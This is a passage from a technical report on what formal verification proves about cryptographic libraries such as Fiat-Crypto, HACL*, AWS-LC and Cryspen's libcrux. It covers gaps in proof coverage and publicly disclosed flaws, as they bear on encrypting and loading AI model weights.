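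Fiat-Crypto generates field arithmetic, the lowest layer of an elliptic-curve system. Its core proofs don't cover the layers above, which include formulas for adding two points on the curve, a loop that multiplies a point by a secret number, code that converts keys to and from bytes, and the protocol that uses the keys. The project's *boringssl notes* list the point operations in BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, as separate code that calls the field arithmetic. Fiat-Crypto's repository contained a counterpart to the main loop for Curve25519, but when the developers wrote the notes, nobody had added it to BoringSSL or proved that it fitted the specifications of the field operations.

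The directory described in BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* now also includes a file of P-256 point operations and two support files with "unverified" in their names. The description attributes only "most" of the files to the generator, and an earlier BoringSSL description mentions further changes to some of the generated 64-bit code. Determining what the proofs cover therefore requires checking each file.

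### Where the code runs

Bhargavan (2025), in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, lists C, Rust and Go as the languages that Fiat-Crypto can produce, and names Firefox's library NSS, WireGuard and Python among the users of HACL\* and EverCrypt. WireGuard is a program for private networks that is part of the Linux kernel. The best-documented adoptions are:

| Software | What it adopted | Possible use on the path of the weights |
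|---|---|---|
| NSS, Firefox's cryptographic library | About 17 algorithms from HACL\* in C, and Vale's assembly for Curve25519 | Depends on the algorithm; key exchange for Curve25519 |
| Linux kernel, including WireGuard | EverCrypt's Curve25519, and code from Fiat-Crypto | Key exchange |
| Python | Hash functions, including the SHA-3 family and BLAKE2, and message authentication with HMAC | Checking that files are unaltered |
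| BoringSSL | Fiat-Crypto's arithmetic for Curve25519 and the NIST curves | Key exchange and signatures |

The NIST curves are US government standards, and *BoringSSL*, a reference page on the library's elliptic-curve code, lists four of them: P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521. The mbedTLS library, the Tezos blockchain and the ElectionGuard voting software have also adopted Everest code. In *crypto*, a proposal to the developers of the Go language, mdempsky suggested importing Fiat-Crypto's code and reported that a trial version for Curve25519 was significantly faster than Go's generic one.

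An owner needs AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305 to encrypt a weight file. Most of the algorithms named here serve other purposes. Ahman and colleagues name no adopter of EverCrypt's AES-GCM in their account of deployments, though that routine would help most with terabytes of weights.

The other algorithms still protect the keys. Curve25519 and P-256 help set up the TLS connection between the confidential virtual machine and the key management service. Signature algorithms such as Ed25519 and ECDSA let a machine check who issued a certificate. HACL\* also includes Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE), a standard for encrypting a message to someone's public key, which would suit sending the data key from the key management service to an attested machine. Speed hardly matters for these tasks. In the 2019 tests, EverCrypt's fastest Curve25519 operation took about 114,000 processor cycles and Fiat-Crypto's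 about 145,000. The difference is roughly ten microseconds, and each connection performs the operation only a few times.

### Why adopters took single routines

The Everest team built EverCrypt as a complete replacement for libraries such as OpenSSL's, but its largest adopters took individual algorithms. HACL\* made this easy because a project could copy a few readable C files into its own source code, whereas most libraries have to be built and shipped whole. The project's engineers could review those files in the usual way and maintain them without the proofs if the researchers stopped supporting them.

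Large projects also had much of what EverCrypt provides already. Ahman and colleagues report that no outside user has asked for the layer that selects an implementation by processor. Most adopters had their own unverified version, which recognised more processors, and more precisely. Swamy gives the Linux kernel as an example and adds that its developers wanted algorithms EverCrypt did not yet have. In 2019 EverCrypt also lacked a source of random numbers, RSA, and optimised assembly for anything but x64.

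Replacing even one routine took work on both sides, because a standard defines what an algorithm computes but not how a program should call it. Python's developers needed code that handles running out of memory, which the original proofs largely didn't cover. They also needed one interface for all six SHA-3 algorithms. The Everest team had to revise both the code and the proofs in time to meet the adopters' deadlines.

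Projects tended to adopt verified code where a particular routine had caused trouble. Python turned to HACL\* after a publicly recorded vulnerability in 2022. Mozilla and WireGuard were interested in a very fast Curve25519 implementation from 2017, until testers compared it with verified code from HACL\* and Fiat-Crypto and found several critical bugs in it. The Everest team then wrote and verified its own version of the design, which ran about 1 per cent faster than the original. According to Swamy, some smaller projects, including the Concordium and Tezos blockchains, took everything because copying the entire directory was easiest.

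When a project uses the whole of EverCrypt, the proofs cover the choice of implementation, apart from the compiler switches. A project that copies single routines makes that choice in its own code, which the proofs don't cover, and an error there could crash the program or send data to an unverified implementation. An owner of model weights who relies on such a project has to find out which implementation runs on the server.

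In *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, engineers working on Amazon's library AWS-LC acknowledged that EverCrypt could match OpenSSL's speed but noted that, as of 2021, such libraries had not gained wide mainstream adoption. They therefore chose to verify code that hundreds of millions of people were already using, beginning with AES-256-GCM and the hash function SHA-384.

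## What has been proved about Amazon's AWS-LC library?

AWS-LC is a general-purpose cryptographic library that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built from BoringSSL and OpenSSL code for its own services and its customers. Kostic and Chapman (2026) report in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* that it performs trillions of operations a day across AWS. Amazon has published machine-checked proofs about the library's AES-GCM, key wrapping, hashing and elliptic-curve arithmetic, which make up most of what an owner needs to encrypt a weight file. Each proof holds only for particular processors and inputs, and the AES-GCM proof does not cover the code that most new servers run.

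### Proving code that was already in use

In 2021, engineers from AWS and the verification company Galois proved AWS-LC's AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 code correct. The code was identical to BoringSSL's at the time and had not been written with verification in mind. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* gives several reasons for leaving it unchanged: rewriting heavily optimised code can introduce errors, the existing code has had more than a decade of testing and audits, and the library could lose its government certification if the code changed. The proofs are therefore in separate files, and the tools that check them are not used to build the library.

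The optimisations make such code hard to verify. Slides from AWS (2024) mention two in AES-GCM code that do not appear in the standard: Karatsuba multiplication, which replaces some multiplications with faster additions, and aggregated reduction, which adds up several products before reducing them.

The team used SAW, a tool Apple also used on its C code. SAW compares a program with a specification written in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms as executable mathematical functions.

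SAW starts with symbolic execution, running the program with symbols in place of actual inputs so that each output is a formula in those symbols. For C, SAW works on the intermediate code that the Clang compiler produces. For assembly, it recovers the instructions from the compiled binary and applies a hand-written model of each one. It treats every buffer as a separate region of memory, and the proof fails if the program might read or write outside a region. Completing the symbolic execution therefore proves memory safety. A solver must then show that the program's formula and the specification's formula agree for all values of the symbols.

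One step of SHA-384 illustrates the difficulty. The specification rotates a 64-bit number x to the right by three different amounts and combines the results with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ:

    S0 x = (x >>> 28) ^ (x >>> 34) ^ (x >>> 39)

The assembly code rotates a copy of x by 5, XORs it with x, rotates the result by 6, XORs it with x again, and rotates that result by 28. The original copy has then moved 5 + 6 + 28 = 39 places, the x from the first XOR has moved 6 + 28 = 34, and the x from the second has moved 28, so the answer is the same as rotating x by 28, 34 and 39 separately and XORing the three results.

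A solver can prove this identity in isolation, but it did not apply the identity when checking the whole hash function. The engineers therefore proved it as a separate rule, used the rule to replace the long formula with the name S0, and configured the solver to treat S0 as a black box. The SHA-384 proof uses 30 such rules.

The complete algorithms were also too large to execute symbolically all at once. The team therefore verified the smallest functions first, then used their specifications in place of their code when verifying the functions that call them. The team used the same method where C code calls assembly routines.

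The work took about nine person-months over six calendar months, including improvements to SAW. A reviewer must read 603 lines of specification but can skip the 1,286 lines of proof scripts, because SAW checks those. The full proofs run in half an hour, fast enough to repeat whenever somebody changes the library. The proofs do not cover timing leaks.

### From fixed sizes to any length

The 2021 proofs covered only fixed input sizes, because SAW could only analyze loops whose number of iterations was set in advance. At each chosen size, the proofs covered every possible key and message, and the team picked sizes that would exercise every branch of the code. The proofs could still have missed a bug that appeared only after many more iterations, so the engineers also inspected the loops by hand. This limitation matters for model weights because an owner is likely to encrypt them in pieces far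 longer than the sizes a solver can handle one by one.

Galois engineers later removed this limit for the functions that process bulk data, in a change to the proofs titled *Add unbounded AES-GCM verification, isolate newer SAW from other proofs*. They used induction, proving that a property holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves it, so it holds after any number of passes. They then deleted the older fixed-size proofs, and a reviewer noticed that the checks ran faster even though they covered more cases.

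The new proof has two weaknesses. Its specification follows the loops of the C code to help SAW recognise them, so it describes an optimised form of AES-GCM. This makes it harder to compare with the official standard than a plain specification would be, and AWS lists this as a gap. SAW also does not check that the induction is well-founded, meaning that the reasoning eventually reaches a starting case. It could therefore accept a circular argument, so people have to rule that out themselves.

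### What the public proofs cover

AWS keeps the proofs in a public repository with a table of verified algorithms and caveats. A companion file, *High-level Specification*, gives the preconditions and guarantees of each function. In the table below, "standard x86-64" means an Intel or AMD processor with the AES-NI, CLMUL and AVX instructions, which Intel's chips have had since Sandy Bridge in 2011.

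| Algorithm | Processors | Input limits | Main caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM | Standard x86-64 without AVX-512 | Whole 16-byte blocks, 12-byte nonce, 16-byte tag | No additional data; specification of an optimised form; induction not fully checked |
| AES-256 key wrap, with or without padding | Standard x86-64 | Selected lengths only | Compiler must keep certain functions separate |
| HMAC with SHA-384 | Standard x86-64 | None listed | Caller must reset the working state to zero before reuse |
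| SHA-384 and SHA-512 | Standard x86-64 | None listed | No plug-in implementations |
| SHA-384 and SHA-512 | Arm Neoverse N1 and V1 | None listed | Different tools for C and assembly; loop structure of one specification not checked against the other |
| HKDF with HMAC-SHA-384 | Standard x86-64 | Selected output lengths only | Listed in May 2024 but since withdrawn from the table |

All these proofs assume that the functions for allocating and freeing memory work correctly.

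The AES-GCM proof does not cover "additional data", which the authentication tag protects but the cipher does not encrypt. This gap could matter to a model's owner who splits a weight file into pieces and includes each piece's number as additional data, so that an attacker cannot reorder the pieces unnoticed. The proof also excludes calls whose length is not a multiple of 16 bytes, but the owner can avoid such calls by padding the last piece.

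Key wrapping protects the data key, so its inputs are very short. Wrapping a 32-byte key produces 40 bytes. Unwrapping must return the original 32 bytes if the built-in integrity check passes, and report an error otherwise. The proof shows this for every value at each of its selected lengths. An owner should check the proof scripts to confirm that 32 bytes is one of them.

HKDF derives several keys from one secret, for example a separate key for each piece of a file. AWS listed a proof for it in May 2024, along with proofs for keys, signatures and key agreement on the elliptic curve P-384. A later version of the table has all four rows commented out without explanation. AWS (2026) also omits HKDF from the summary that accompanies version 1.67.0 of the library, so an owner should not count HKDF as currently verified. SHA-256, which many tools use to check downloaded files, is not in the table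 at all.

The proofs also depend on how AWS compiles the code. The engineers compiled most of it with Clang 10, and the results carry over to any compiler that produces equivalent code. SAW could not handle some functions once the compiler had inlined them (merged them into their callers), so the engineers patched those functions to prevent inlining. One of them, which key wrapping uses, only returns its input and exists to stop the compiler from making an optimisation that could undermine constant-time behaviour.

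A proof can fail under a newer compiler even when the program still works. In 2025 the SAW developer sauclovian-g tried to add AWS-LC's SHA-384 proof back to SAW's own tests, but the proof failed. A colleague suspected that a newer version of Clang had optimised the code further. The program's formula no longer contained a function that the proof treated as a black box, but the specification's formula still did, so the solver could not match the two formulas.

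### The code that newer servers choose

AWS-LC contains several implementations of AES-GCM and chooses one based on the processor's features, which it records in a global variable. The proof applies only when this variable has AVX-512 switched off. AVX-512 is a set of instructions that work on 512 bits at a time, and code that uses it can process several AES blocks at once.

Most servers that run confidential virtual machines now have these instructions. Intel offers TDX on recent Xeon processors, most of which include AVX-512, and AMD added AVX-512 to its server chips with fourth-generation EPYC. On such machines, AWS-LC will normally decrypt weights with code that the proof doesn't cover. Third-generation EPYC chips support SEV-SNP but lack AVX-512, so they may still use the verified code.

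AWS reported in December 2024 that the newer code had raised AES-256-GCM throughput for 16 KB messages by an average of 115 per cent on Intel's Ice Lake, which has AVX-512, and Amazon's Graviton4. An owner who disabled AVX-512 in the library to satisfy the proof's precondition could therefore lose around half this throughput. That may be acceptable for a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks.

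The 2021 proof also applied to BoringSSL's AES-GCM code, but BoringSSL has since changed too. Its *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* adds a separate implementation, adapted from code written for the Linux kernel, for processors with AVX-512 or its successor, AVX10.

The January 2026 summary lists AES-GCM as verified on standard x86-64 processors and includes a general warning about caveats, but it omits the AVX-512 restriction, which appears in the proof repository's table and specification. The table also lists no AES-GCM proof for Arm, the architecture Graviton servers use. The x86-64 proofs for key wrapping, HMAC and SHA-2 have no AVX-512 restriction.

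### Proofs about machine code

AWS uses the proof assistant HOL Light to verify the machine code of its assembly library, s2n-bignum. Kostic, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS*, say the library began in 2018, two years before AWS-LC. s2n-bignum supplies AWS-LC with arithmetic for RSA on Arm, and for X25519, Ed25519 and the curves P-256, P-384 and P-521 on both Arm and x86-64. Harrison (2024), in *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software*, gives its aims as competitive speed, a proof for every function and constant-time style throughout.

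Each proof works through the code one instruction at a time. On an Arm processor, for example, the four bytes 00 00 01 8B encode an instruction to add register x1 to register x0. HOL Light decodes them using its model of the processor and derives that x0 now holds the sum of the two old values modulo 2^64 and that the processor moves on to the instruction four bytes later. Repeating this for each instruction, with symbols for the inputs, gives a description of the final state. Automated steps then remove the details of registers and memory, leaving a mathematical statement for an engineer to prove.

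These proofs need no assumption about a compiler, whereas SAW's C proofs trust Clang to translate its intermediate code correctly into machine code.

Verification has not made these routines slow. AWS reports that RSA signing on its Graviton2 processor became 33 to 94 per cent faster, depending on key size, in the release that introduced a verified version of the main operation.

### AES-XTS, the storage cipher

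AES-XTS is a disk encryption method that AWS uses in services such as its EBS storage volumes and DynamoDB database. An owner who stores weights on an encrypted EBS volume therefore relies on AES-XTS, even if the weight file is itself encrypted. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS*, published in March 2026, describes how engineers added a version for Arm processors to s2n-bignum, with the largest proof in that library so far.

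The cipher divides a disk sector into 16-byte blocks. For each block P, it computes

    C = E(K1, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES encryption, K1 is a key and ⊕ means XOR. The value T, called the tweak, depends on the block's position. The cipher encrypts the sector number with a second key and multiplies the result by a different power of a fixed element for each block. Identical data in two places therefore produces different ciphertext. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, which leaves no room for an authentication tag, so AES-XTS alone cannot reliably detect tampering as AES-GCM does.

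An input may end with an incomplete block, which AES-XTS handles by "ciphertext stealing". Suppose the input is 40 bytes long, which is two full 16-byte blocks and 8 leftover bytes. The cipher encrypts the second block and uses the first 8 bytes of the result as the end of the ciphertext. It appends the other 8 bytes to the leftover plaintext to make a full block, then encrypts that block and stores the result as the second block of ciphertext.

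AWS-LC already had fast Arm code for all this, but its structure was hard to follow. The main loop processed five blocks at a time and had two extra exits, and the code repeatedly adjusted its counter and its position in the input to avoid reading past the end. This time, the engineers changed the code before verifying it. They gave the loop a single exit and wrote a separate branch for each possible number of remaining blocks, from one to four. They also ran the encryption code through SLOTHY, a program that reorders Arm instructions for speed. For typical 512-byte inputs, the new version ran about as fast as the old one or slightly faster.

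The theorem covers every input length from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, nearly 17 million lengths. For encryption, the engineers proved each case with fewer than five full blocks separately. For longer inputs they used a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass. It describes the contents of the registers, the tweaks for the next blocks and the part of the output already written. A 512-byte sector has 32 blocks, so the loop processes 30 of them in six passes and the branch for two remaining blocks processes the rest. The decryption proof is similar but divides the cases at six blocks. All the cases use a separate theorem about ciphertext stealing.

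AES has no short formula like those of elliptic-curve arithmetic, so the specification has to spell out its steps. The engineers modelled the specification on the IEEE 1619 standard and tested it on sample inputs before starting the main proof.

In March 2026, the functional correctness proofs for these routines were complete, but the safety proofs were not. The engineers had proved memory safety and constant-time behaviour only for the ciphertext-stealing subroutines of encryption and decryption. They had not yet covered the main loops and the other branches, but they expected the same method to work. The missing memory-safety proof is important because s2n-bignum's correctness theorems do not rule out reading beyond a buffer. By October 2025, AWS had already completed both kinds of proof for all the assembly routines it had identified for use in AWS-LC.

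These proofs could prevent bugs like one in AWS-LC 1.62.1. According to AWS's *Releases*, that version's AES-256-XTS code for Arm corrupted the ciphertext of inputs between 17 and 31 bytes about half the time. The later theorem covers such inputs, which consist of one full block and a partial one, so the engineers could not have completed the proof for code with this bug. Disk sectors are much longer and would not have triggered it. AWS also fixed an out-of-bounds read in the AES-XTS decryption code for AVX-512 processors, which the Arm proof does not cover.

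A verified AES-XTS routine exists, but the January 2026 summary does not list it among the s2n-bignum functions in AWS-LC. An owner would have to check whether a later version has adopted the verified code.

### Joining proofs from different tools

AWS has used SAW, HOL Light, Coq and an in-house tool for Arm code called NSym, and each describes programs and memory in its own way. Their results are hard to combine, as the withdrawn P-384 proofs show. P-384 matters for protecting weights because AMD's processors use it to sign the attestation reports of confidential virtual machines.

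AWS used SAW and Coq to verify the upper layers of P-384, such as multiplying a curve point by a secret number. These proofs assume that the field arithmetic underneath meets a specification from Fiat-Crypto. But in the builds that AWS verified, the arithmetic comes from s2n-bignum, whose proofs use a different specification, written for HOL Light. Both specifications describe arithmetic modulo the same prime, so they probably agree, but AWS has no machine-checked proof that they do.

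A small difference between the specifications could cause an error. Suppose one specification required a result between 0 and p − 1, while the other required only a 384-bit number with the correct remainder modulo p. Because p is slightly less than 2^384, a routine that met the second specification could return p when the answer should be 0. An upper layer that tested for zero by checking for 384 zero bits would then get the wrong result, even though both proofs were valid.

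AWS points out that a developer can close this gap by building the library with Fiat-Crypto's own arithmetic, but this means giving up s2n-bignum's faster, hand-optimised code. To keep that code, someone would have to express both specifications in one system and prove that the code meets the specification the upper layers need.

A similar gap affects SHA-2 on Arm, where SAW covers the C code and NSym covers the assembly. AWS assumes that a result proved in one tool holds in the other and that the C code passes the right values to the assembly. The SHA-2 proof on x86-64 does not need these assumptions, because SAW handles both languages with one model of memory. EverCrypt also avoids them by using F\* to check its proofs for both languages.

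## Where have flaws appeared in libraries described as verified?

A cryptographic library can have correct proofs for some of its code and still have vulnerabilities in the rest. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new, in two Rust libraries from Cryspen (called CE Labs in some of Kobeissi's texts). The libraries are libcrux, a general cryptographic library, and hpke-rs, which implements the HPKE standard for public-key encryption. Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code and four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. However, the faults are in public code, and Cryspen has fixed many of them.

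### Flaws outside the proofs

The messaging app Signal uses libcrux's ML-KEM code in its post-quantum ratchet, which repeatedly replaces a conversation's keys. Signal's *spqr-syft* (2025), a copy of the ratchet's source code, calls an "incremental" version of ML-KEM that handles the ciphertext in two parts. libcrux has several implementations for different processors, and they used inconsistent byte orders. For example, the number 3328 can be stored in two bytes as 13, 0 or as 0, 13. If one implementation writes 13, 0 and another reads the bytes in the opposite order, the second gets 13 instead of 3328. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, reports that the mismatch caused decryption failures on several operating systems. A proof that each implementation performs ML-KEM's arithmetic correctly would not rule out this bug unless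 the specification also fixed the byte order.

Another flaw appeared only on some Arm processors. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda ran libcrux's ML-DSA code with the same seed on an Ampere server chip and an Apple chip and got different keys and signatures. The Apple chip has a special instruction for the hash function SHA-3. On chips without it, libcrux ran an unverified substitute that passed the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), the incorrect hashes led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

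The most serious flaw was in hpke-rs. A sender can encrypt many messages in one HPKE session, and the library computes each message's nonce from a counter. It stored the counter as a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 2^32 messages, about 4.3 billion. The library's overflow check did not catch this because it compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. A debug build would have stopped when the counter overflowed, but a release build, the optimised form that developers ship, carried on and repeated its nonces.

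AES-GCM encrypts a plaintext P by XORing it with a stream of bytes S, which depends on the key and the nonce. If two messages share a nonce, they also share S, and anyone who combines their ciphertexts can remove it:

    C1 ⊕ C2 = (P1 ⊕ S) ⊕ (P2 ⊕ S) = P1 ⊕ P2

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an attacker who knows one plaintext can read the other. Reusing a nonce also reveals the key used to create authentication tags, which lets the attacker forge messages. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in the Rust community's database of security flaws, rates the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3. It says programs that use the single-message functions are unaffected.

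A key management service that sends one data key per session would therefore be safe. An owner who encrypted a one-terabyte weight file in a single session would reach the limit only by splitting the file into pieces smaller than about 233 bytes. The flaw is more dangerous for a service that keeps one session open for all its traffic, since 1,000 messages a second would exhaust the counter in 50 days.

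A smaller mistake in a related package, libcrux-psq, is more relevant to loading weights. The verified AES-GCM routine correctly returned an error when a tag did not match, but the wrapper around it was written as if errors could not occur, so it crashed. The correct error handling was on the next line, commented out. If a program that loads weights had such a wrapper, anyone able to change one byte of the stored file could stop the model from starting.

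The two flaws in ML-DSA signature checking involve rules that the code appeared to enforce but did not fully enforce. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) explains that, in the smallest version of ML-DSA, a verifier must reject a signature containing a number of size 130,994 or more. libcrux set the limit at 262,066, but the encoding cannot represent a number larger than 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. The other check, on a running count, tested the previous row's value instead of the current one and therefore missed the last row. A dishonest signer could exploit either mistake to produce signatures that libcrux accepted and correct implementations rejected. Cryspen fixed both in March 2026.

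### Errors in the specifications and proofs

The fast version of libcrux's ML-DSA code uses AVX2, a set of Intel and AMD instructions that work on several numbers at once. Cryspen's engineers had to describe these instructions to F\* by hand. Their definition of multiplication for two 16-bit numbers amounted to

    multiply(x, y) = x × x

The definition multiplies x by x instead of by y, apparently because someone typed x twice. The same file contains axioms that describe ordinary multiplication, and F\* accepts axioms without proof. For x = 3 and y = 0, the axioms give 0 and the definition gives 9. Anyone who can derive 0 = 9 in a proof system can prove anything, including that faulty code is correct.

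The contradiction went unnoticed because the engineers had hidden the definition from the solver, which worked only from the axioms. Symbolic Software's claim that no further work on the AVX2 proofs can succeed until someone corrects the definition seems too strong. Proofs that use only the axioms are about ordinary multiplication, which is what the processor performs, and should remain valid after the correction. Proofs that unfold the hidden definition may fail, so someone has to identify them. The mistake did not affect the running program.

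The other three errors concern ML-KEM, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes them in detail. One is a wrong rounding constant. ML-KEM stores some numbers compressed to d bits, and expands such a number x by calculating (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d and rounding down. Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1), so for d = 1 and x = 1 it gave 2496 instead of 1665. For d = 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, although Symbolic Software states that they disagree on every input for every d in use.

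The specification of encryption also left out a step, so it produced the wrong ciphertext for almost every input. ML-KEM converts polynomials into another form to multiply them quickly, and the specification did not convert the product back before adding ordinary polynomials to it. Running the specification on an official test vector, as Ho and colleagues did with theirs, would very probably have exposed the mistake.

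The last error is a false lemma, which states that certain 12-bit numbers (0 to 4095) all fit in a single bit. F\* never checked it because Cryspen's build settings "admit" slow modules by default, so F\* accepts their proofs without running the solver. Symbolic Software found no automated test that changed this setting, yet Cryspen's status table listed the module as verified for correctness.

### Cryspen's reply

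Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded to the first findings on 12 February 2026. He argued that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. His main evidence was that nine years of use had revealed two errors in HACL\*'s specifications and more in its C stubs, which users typically found on platforms that the project's automated tests did not support.

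Bhargavan described libcrux as a young, pre-release library and said its repository documented which modules and properties Cryspen had proved. He took personal responsibility for the faulty SHA-3 substitute, which had never run on the newer Arm machines he used for testing. Cryspen had begun revising its website and repositories to describe the guarantees more precisely, and was clarifying its policies on vulnerability reports and security advisories.

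The older documentation partly supports him. Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) claimed proofs for the portable and AVX2 versions of the code, but not for the Arm Neon version. But it also counted serialization and the high-level algorithms as verified, although the build accepted some modules in both categories without checking their proofs. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, puts the share of deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4 per cent.

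Bhargavan also wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code." Symbolic Software responded by citing the three ML-KEM errors, and later revisions of Kobeissi's study list four errors, all in specifications and proofs about Rust code that was itself correct. These errors don't contradict Bhargavan if "verified code" means only the program, but he counted specification errors as bugs when he described HACL\*, and by that standard his statement did not hold. The statement also gave users little assurance about the admitted modules, because nobody had checked the proofs needed to verify them.

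Another flaw became public in May. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reports that the AVX2 code for ML-DSA could accept an invalid signature under a maliciously generated key. Cryspen's build listed the AVX2 arithmetic among the modules to be fully verified, but it is unclear from the advisory whether a checked proof covered the faulty function.

In a comparison of five ML-KEM libraries, including libcrux, bshastry found no disagreement in about 181 million calls. That makes a frequent error in ML-KEM's main operations unlikely, though random testing can easily miss a rare one.

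The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Cryspen closed Kobeissi's proposed fixes, blocked his account and called his disclosures irresponsible. Bhargavan's reply did not mention the repeated nonces. According to flyingpenguin, he later told *The Register*, "we did not do great with these advisories," and Cryspen filed advisories in March. The hpke-rs advisory in GitHub's database credits Kobeissi with first reporting the counter overflow. Users of the software depend on these records because automated tools check a program's components against them and don't warn about flaws that have no entry.

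### The critique of hax

Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate Rust code into F\*. If the translation changes the meaning of the code, a valid proof can be about a different program from the one that runs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, identifies three kinds of gap: the translation can distort the code, the proofs can rely on operations that are not specified fully enough in F\*, and developers can assume facts without proving them. He wrote five example programs that pass functional tests and go through hax without warnings, yet contain a security gap. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that F\* fully verified three of them.

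One of the three abuses a command that tells F\* to take a statement as true. The program should clear a certain bit of an Ed25519 signing key but sets it instead, and the next line tells F\* to assume the bit is clear. F\* then has contradictory facts and accepts everything that follows. This requires a careless or dishonest developer, and a reviewer can find every such command with a text search.

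Another flaw depends on the difference between debug and release builds, as the counter flaw in hpke-rs did. hax models only the debug build, which stops on overflow, whereas a release build continues with a wrong value. The proof still holds for callers that satisfy the function's precondition, so the danger again comes from unverified callers.

The third concerns ChaCha20, which rotates 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F\* library declares a name and type for rotation but doesn't define what it computes, and Symbolic Software argues that a program rotating by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would verify just as well. That is true if the proof only shows that the program never crashes. A full correctness proof should still fail, because nothing in the library lets F\* prove that a rotation by 15 equals the rotation by 16 in the specification.

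The two remaining examples involve loops that repeat until a random value passes a test. Both ML-KEM and ML-DSA need such loops. Unless the developer adds an annotation, hax translates them into a form that F\* can't prove anything useful about. F\* rejected both files, for what Symbolic Software considers an unrelated reason, but projects that use hax often "admit" modules with these loops, which tells F\* to accept them without proof. The risk is therefore that nobody proves the property, rather than that F\* accepts a false proof of it.

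hax also ignores the clean-up code that Rust runs when a program has finished with a value. Programs commonly use this code to erase keys from memory, so a proof made with hax would not show that a data key disappears after use. Symbolic Software says that fixing this would mean translating from a later stage of Rust's compilation, as Aeneas does. It also acknowledges that hax provides real verification for simple arithmetic and loops of fixed length.

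Symbolic Software told hax's maintainers about the loop problem before publishing and says the fix is one line. Cryspen does not appear to have published a response to the critique. In February, Bhargavan had already listed hax among the tools that users must trust and said Cryspen was experimenting with Lean for some proofs.

### Five ways a verification boundary can fail

Kobeissi sorts the flaws into five types, which Red Sky Alliance summarises. Their consequences for a service that decrypts model weights differ widely:

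| Type of failure | Example | Possible effect on a weight-decryption service |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model in the proof | SHA-3 on some Arm chips | Machines derive different keys, and the weights do not load |
| Code that calls a verified routine omits a check or mishandles an error | Repeated nonces; crash on a bad tag | An attacker reads encrypted data or stops the service |
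| The specification leaves out a rule that users need | ECDSA signatures that anyone can change into a second valid form | Little, unless the service uses signatures to recognise repeated requests |
| Glue code combines verified parts wrongly | ML-DSA check on the wrong count | The service accepts a signature that it should reject |
| The specification or proof is wrong | Multiplication defined as x × x | The owner relies on a guarantee that does not exist |

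Mistakes in the calling code and glue code are the most likely to expose weights, because that code sets the nonce and accepts or rejects signatures. A wrong result inside a cipher more often causes an outage, because the other side cannot decrypt the data or rejects its tag.

Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports further flaws in Cryspen's TLS software. One package rejected about 75 per cent of valid ECDSA P-256 signatures, which caused connections to fail. The usual encoding puts an extra zero byte before a number whose top bit is 1, and the code rejected any number with that byte. Each signature contains two numbers, each with an even chance of needing the extra byte, so only a quarter of signatures passed. Bertie, an experimental TLS program that has been a subject of verification research, had a more dangerous flaw. Its client accepted a certificate from anyone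 who held the matching private key, without checking who had issued it or whether it named the right server. An attacker on the network could have used this to impersonate a key management service.

### AWS-LC's flaws in 2026

Kobeissi found the same five types of failure in AWS's verified cryptography but judged that AWS managed them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, AWS states that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries, reruns the proofs automatically after every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. Its public summaries still need checking against those records because they can leave out restrictions, such as the AVX-512 restriction on AES-GCM.

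Kobeissi's method for auditing any such library requires only a text editor and command-line tools. The auditor looks for code that the build excludes or admits, compares the specifications with the published standards, confirms that the proofs reach the solver, and checks the documentation against the build settings.

In March 2026, AWS disclosed four flaws in AWS-LC. AWS (2026) reported three of them in bulletin 2026-005. Two were in the function that verifies objects in PKCS7, a format for signed data. One let an attacker bypass the certificate check for all but the last signer when an object had several. The other let an attacker bypass the signature check when an object included a section called authenticated attributes. The third flaw was a timing leak in AES-CCM, another form of authenticated encryption, which could let an attacker learn whether a tag was valid. AWS fixed all three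 in version 1.69.0. The AI security company AISLE had helped to find two of the three.

AWS's *CVE-2026-4428* (2026), bulletin 2026-010, describes an error in how AWS-LC checked for revoked certificates. Issuers publish lists of revoked certificates, which should no longer be trusted, and some split the lists into parts. AWS-LC could match a certificate with the wrong part and so accept one that had been revoked. The error affected only programs that had switched on revocation checks and used split lists. AWS fixed it in version 1.71.0. This error and the AES-CCM leak were also present in AWS-LC-FIPS, the edition for users who need government certification.

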